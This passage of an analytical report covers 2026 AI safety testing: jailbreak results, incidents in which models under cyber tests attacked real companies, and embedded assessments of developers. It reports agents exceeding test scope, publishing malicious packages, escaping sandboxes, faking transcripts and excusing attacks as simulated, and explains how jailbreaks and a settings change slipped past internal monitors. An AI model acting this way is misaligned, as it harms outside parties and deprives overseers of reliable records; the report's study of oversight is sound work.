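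Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, is the newest of the three models but did worst. By then Franco had switched to a different attacking model because the first was no longer the strongest available, so a better attacker may explain some of the increase, but the gap is still too large to ignore. It was widest on subjects such as psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attacks with one method succeeded. Protecting a model better against cyber misuse evidently does not guarantee better protection in other areas.

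The later models need their own tests for cyber misuse. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5's hacking skills, so a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 would be at least as valuable to an attacker as one of Fable 5. Yet Jones reported that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before release, so the institute that had come closest to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 apparently had no chance to test the new generation first. The June bounty hours are even weaker evidence for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, since most of them went into attacking Opus 4.8.

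## Incidents caused by the tests themselves

In late July 2026, UK AISI discovered that models it was testing had targeted real people and organisations over the internet. A few days earlier, Anthropic had found that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests in environments built by Irregular. OpenAI, Meta and Google later reported the same about their own models. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were already public by then, so the findings came too late to affect the decisions to release them. But the findings revealed a danger that tests of safeguards do not measure, and testers had to reconsider how realistic a test should be.

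### What happened at UK AISI

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. As usual in its capability tests, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It also gave the models open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the simulated networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed.

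In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and Sol took two, both in a single run. Most came from one Mythos 5 agent that tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for part of the exercise.

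The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

Sol's actions were less serious. It used an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, registered accounts with outside providers and made attack files reachable from the internet. OpenAI reported that the setup did not work and that there was no evidence that any outside system had contacted it.

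AISI attributed the incident partly to its own choices. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope. The prompt cannot fully explain the incident, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It admitted that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

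### The tests that were meant to be offline

In Irregular's tests, unlike AISI's, the models were not supposed to have internet access. According to their instructions, they had none, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one scenario, Irregular had also given an invented company a name that matched a real website, and some models attacked that website.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found when it reviewed 141,006 past runs:

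- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company with the matching name in four runs. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before the package site removed it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

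Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. It also reports that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. These attacks did damage, unlike the attempts at AISI.

OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website in the same way and operated the site with credentials it found. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such cases on his blog, quotes Meta's confirmation that its Muse Spark model had breached a company during an Irregular test. He also quotes a September Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google had known since July but had considered public disclosure unnecessary because the model caused no harm and ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

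Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and argues that the public disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The computer scientist Alan Woodward objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several attacks one incident. He also complained that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's post. Irregular wrote that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but did not give the number of simulations, so readers cannot work out how many incidents there were.

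### What the incidents show about the models

One confirmed case is enough to show that a model can attack real people without anyone asking it to. How often this happens is a different matter, and the two sets of tests give very different figures:

| | UK AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| What the prompt told the model about the internet | Nothing about how to use it | That there was none |
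| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 10 of 122 | 6 of 141,006 in Anthropic's first review |
| Known harm | None found | Stolen credentials, access to production data, deleted records |

Incidents occurred in about 8% of runs at AISI and about one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review. AISI's rate was nearly 2,000 times higher partly because it connected every run to the internet, while Anthropic reviewed all runs in which a model could have obtained access. Neither figure measures the rate in ordinary use, where people rarely tell a model to break into a network and let it work unattended for a day.

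AISI's figures also cannot be used to compare the models fairly. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left credentials and instructions in public for others to use, and later agents found them. Had the runs been independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty. The other five models together had 44 runs without an incident. That is about nine each if AISI divided them evenly, too few to rule out a rate as high as Mythos 5's for any one of them.

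Anthropic's interpretation of its incidents changed within six weeks. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with added signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, may have been luck, since the model continued its attack in most reruns.

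Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave with real targets.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments run for AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed it too. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.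 This seems right, because otherwise a model could excuse almost any action in a test by calling the test unreal.

### What they add when the safeguards were off

Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. This is reassuring about deliberate hacking through the public model. But a capture-the-flag exercise consists of hacking, so the classifiers would probably have stopped much of the exercise before the model reached a real target. The finding is less informative about permitted tasks, such as long programming jobs, in which a model might overstep without doing anything that looks like a cyberattack.

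Other protections were less effective. The classifiers that supervise Claude's autonomous work in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the malicious package from Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

The evidence is more relevant to Mythos 5 itself. AISI stressed that the configurations it tested were not commercially available. But Anthropic's vetted partners also use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards built into Fable 5, so their access is much closer to the test conditions than the public's is. Anthropic wrote in August that it was preparing separate security practices for these partners.

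The incidents also involve a kind of harm that the risk calculation by Clymer and colleagues leaves out, because nobody was trying to misuse the models. Jailbreak tests alone would have given a developer no warning. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment of this severity either, and has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### How the testers noticed

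General monitoring alerted AISI's security team on the morning of 28 July that data was leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Nobody had been watching the runs live for actions outside their scope. AISI told OpenAI about Sol's part in the incident on 3 August, the day before it published its report.

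Anthropic discovered its incidents only through a review it began on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a separate case in which OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, some of which dated from April.

Irregular explained that such cases are hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to carry out, and ordinary security tools flag most of them. The incidents also usually came late, after hundreds of turns. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before offering testing as a service. AISI's study of cheating by models, published on 21 July, was an earlier warning, a week before AISI's own alert.

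AISI then searched its older tests for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. iTnews reported that by early August AISI had scanned around 40,000 transcripts containing close to four million messages. A capability score shows whether a model solved its task, but not what else it did, so older reports that mention no harmful behaviour are weak evidence that there was none.

Finding no cases in 40,000 transcripts would not rule the behaviour out. By the rule of three, it would put the rate in those tests below about one in 13,000 if the scan caught every case, or one in 6,700 if it caught only half. The transcripts also average about 100 messages, and Irregular's incidents usually came later than that, so many of the older runs may have been too short for the behaviour to appear. Searches can also be incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the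 January incident, and the company later scanned about 481 million transcripts before concluding that there were no other incidents as serious.

### Online or offline

Security firms have long kept dangerous software in sandboxes, isolated test environments with no route to the outside. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg report from 26 August, describes a debate among AI laboratories and security specialists over whether AI models should still be tested this way. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, wanted tests to match the real threat as closely as possible, which for some models may mean allowing controlled internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a model that cannot look anything up or download a tool may appear less dangerous than it is.

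Federico Charosky of the security firm Quorum Cyber argued that there was no going back, because models were already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not. He is right that this is happening, but that is a poor reason to continue it. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelOne, another security firm, warned that there might be victims nobody knew about.

The summer's incidents do not show how much realism internet access adds. Irregular wrote that the real website in its scenario lacked common protections and that most frontier models could easily exploit it, so the attacks on it revealed little about any model's skill. Offline tests are not completely safe either, because a misconfiguration can break the isolation, as happened at Irregular, or a model can break out, as OpenAI's did.

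Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Tests run without internet access by default, and testers check the isolation before each evaluation. They first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and they confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), which may turn out to be false. A monitor follows each run live and ends it if the model oversteps its limits. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model does so.

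These checks take time, and Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Developers that want both careful preparation and useful results will probably have to give testers more time. OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside tests, including how it assesses requests for internet access and when a test has to stop.

AISI announced in August that it would build finer network controls into its cyber ranges, monitor runs as they happen and require a specific justification for internet access. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. AISI (2026) later summarised the principle behind the changes, which is that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. By 23 October, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet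 access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Scores from before and after this change may not be directly comparable, because a model that could once fetch its own tools may now have only those the testers provide.

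## What assessors inside the company can add

Anthropic found its summer incidents by searching its own records. An outsider who only sends requests to a model cannot search those records or see how staff use unreleased models, who reads jailbreak reports, whether a fix reached every product, or what the company's monitors miss. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outsiders investigate such questions through embedded assessments. The assessors get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices.

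### What testers at the interface miss

Some problems appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

Outside testers usually receive a model shortly before its release, which would have been too late to catch these failures or to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing in July. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument. Apollo has an interest because it wants to do embedded work itself, but the timing supports its case.

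A finished model may also show no trace of behaviour that was visible during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in how often OpenAI's o3 stated that it was being evaluated, from 2% of cases early in one stage of training to over 20% later. A tester who has only the final model can measure the final rate, but cannot tell that it rose or which part of the training raised it.

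Outsiders also often cannot tell whether a repair reached the public, although this is a simpler question. After UK AISI could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, although hired red-teamers had also helped check it. An assessor who could read the settings of both versions might have spotted the configuration fault while UK AISI still had time to test.

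Developers can also disclose internal problems themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Readers can study those cases, but they have no way of knowing how many others OpenAI left out or never noticed.

### How an embedded assessment works

Charnock and colleagues describe three sources of evidence: the developer's live systems, its staff and its documents. Suppose a company states that its monitors cover 99.9% of what its AI agents do. An assessor could check the company's documents to see how it calculated the figure, ask the engineers what they left out, and run a test agent to see whether its actions reach a monitor. The documents might be out of date, the engineers might be mistaken, and the test might miss a rare case, so the assessor needs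 all three.

The paper recommends starting with the risks from a developer's own use of AI. Agents inside a company may have fewer restrictions than public products, and some can reach model weights or start training runs. Assessors would examine how the company monitors these agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether models remain aligned throughout training and use. They would check how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covers, how accurate the monitoring is, and whether someone reviews alarms in time to prevent harm.

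Deep access can be safer for the developer when assessors work on site. They can use company laptops in a secure room, so credentials and sensitive data do not have to cross the internet. European Central Bank inspectors already work in lockable offices with read-only access to the systems of the bank they are inspecting.

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be present continuously, as they are at American nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident inspectors. AI developers change their internal systems so often that the findings of a short visit soon go out of date. If a developer also chooses when each visit happens, it may invite assessors mainly when it expects good results.

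### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

METR found that the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, and that a small change in settings could remove the label. Because of a bug, the monitoring also missed subagents. Basic jailbreaks reliably got past the monitors, even when a monitor had received a warning about the attack. METR described the labelling flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester working only through the interface would probably never have found it.

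One person found these serious gaps in three weeks. But METR examined only some of the monitors, and in its account of the exercise it does not mention what happened after a monitor raised an alarm. The response matters because an alert that an agent is deleting data is of little use if nobody reads it until the next day.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR did this kind of work again after the break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the site's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour.

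OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which the agents escaped. The figure includes both harmless and dangerous activity, so it can be accurate even when the riskiest work is not monitored. OpenAI later extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

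The records were also unreliable. The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had faked the record, so that the commands and outputs shown did not match what they had done. On site, the investigators could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts.

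The assessors had planned two days on site but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to cover, and their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that both assessments involved few evaluators, ran for short periods and covered a narrow range of activity.

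### What METR could show about Anthropic's progress

METR next used Anthropic's internal data to study how fast the company's models were improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

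Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, since a description of how AI speeds up research also shows others how to do it. But the redactions leave readers with a conclusion and only the weaker part of the evidence for it.

Readers can still test Anthropic's released models and see whether public scores rise at a rate that fits the estimate. They cannot check the internal data, how much of the speed-up came from AI, or whether every redaction was necessary, so they have to trust METR on these points. One reason to trust METR is that it also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which an evaluator trying to please the company would be unlikely to publish.

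The redacted evidence matters for policy. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The redacted evidence might help outsiders judge whether that distinction is sound.

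### The dismissed researchers

Assessors also learn from employees, who need to know what they are allowed to share. Washenko (2026) reported on 1 October, in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, that OpenAI had dismissed three people for allegedly sharing information with an external AI safety group.

OpenAI and the researchers it fired gave conflicting accounts of the dismissals. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes OpenAI's statement that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he did it. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Balesni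 carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI did not say what the three had disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, or it will never give assessors access to its secrets. But if Korbak's account is correct, even an employee whose job was to deal with an assessor could not be sure what he was allowed to say. The researchers feared that the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to voice safety concerns.

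### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the evaluators' own descriptions.

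| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; later, under a preliminary agreement, its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
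| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; unpaid; one public report |

If all six of Apollo's staff stay for the full four months, they will have more than thirty times the working time METR had at Anthropic in March. Whether they can use that time well depends on their access. Apollo planned to examine training, evaluations and internal use, but *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had described a two-stage pilot, so the scope may widen later. If it does not, Apollo will be unable to say whether models have worked against OpenAI during internal use.

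Access to staff is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

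An approved list protects the employees on it because they no longer have to guess whether they may talk to assessors. But the people with the most useful criticism may not be on it, and a worried employee is unlikely to speak up if the employer will hear of it first.

### Who controls what the assessors publish

The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for redactions. Apollo says, in terms quoted by Mowshowitz, that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

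Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might say that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't access the logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out true statements that only its own records could prove.

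Transluce will have access to at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, and to models' unedited written reasoning. METR has found that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read a model's reasoning, against 52% when they could not. However, Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders can examine only through inside access. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined.

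Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Disclosing such limits helps readers judge an assessor's report. For example, if Transluce finds no serious fault in OpenAI's tests, readers can look up which tests and transcripts it could not see.

### Which of the five claims gain support

Brundage and colleagues rate audits on four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what a tester receives:

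- AAL-1 was the best existing practice in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues propose it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that matters.

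By this description, the embedded assessments so far go beyond AAL-1 in depth of access but fall short of AAL-2, because each covers only a small part of a company. OpenAI could still have misled its assessors by choosing which records to show them. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident noticed some gaps in their data but could not be sure they had noticed all of them.

Inside access could strengthen the five claims within "safe to deploy" to very different degrees:

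| Claim | What an embedded assessor could check | What assessors have covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the model's dangerous capabilities | Full internal results, including those from earlier checkpoints | The speed of progress at Anthropic |
| The safeguards hold against the attackers who matter | Records of real attacks and of banned accounts | Monitors of internal agents, but not public safeguards |
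| Outsiders tested what the public gets | The settings of the tested and the released versions | Not covered |
| The developer notices failures and fixes them fast | Alarms, incoming reports and the time each repair took | Gaps in monitoring at both companies, but not the speed of repairs |
| The remaining harm is tolerable | The developer's own estimates of harm | Not covered |

Assessors inside the company can help most with claims about the released version and about whether the company notices failures, because the evidence for both is in the company's settings and logs. An assessor could determine in a day whether a particular fix had reached every product. But OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they will do little to show whether the public version of a model has the safeguards that outsiders tested.

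Inside access adds less to the claim about attackers, because someone still has to try to break the safeguards. But it can expose the risk of a model causing harm before anyone decides whether to release it, which the five claims leave out.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that these assessments may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight. The agreement with Transluce provides a route to OpenAI's board committee, but does not require the company to delay a release.

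### The price in confidentiality and independence

Assessors inside a company may overhear trade secrets that have nothing to do with their work. Charnock and colleagues propose keeping them away from unrelated projects, checking what they take off site, and making them wait before they can join a competitor. Some American bank examiners must similarly wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised.

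Courts can also force an assessor to disclose what it knows. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a judge ordered the bank to produce a report it had commissioned from a security consultant. A developer that expects a similar order may show its assessors less, particularly if competitors avoid the risk by not inviting any.

The longer assessors stay, the harder it is to protect their independence, because they come to depend on the goodwill of people they see every day. Charnock et al. therefore suggest that off-site colleagues review the assessors' findings. OpenAI also approves which of Transluce's staff may take part, though it may screen them only for problems such as security risks and conflicts of interest. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.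 He thinks Goodfire's pilot looks much like contract work, which could well make OpenAI's models safer but would not be an independent check on OpenAI.

Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. Such clauses might persuade more companies to take part. But a company could then cancel the assessments that went badly, and the published ones would make its practices look better than they are.
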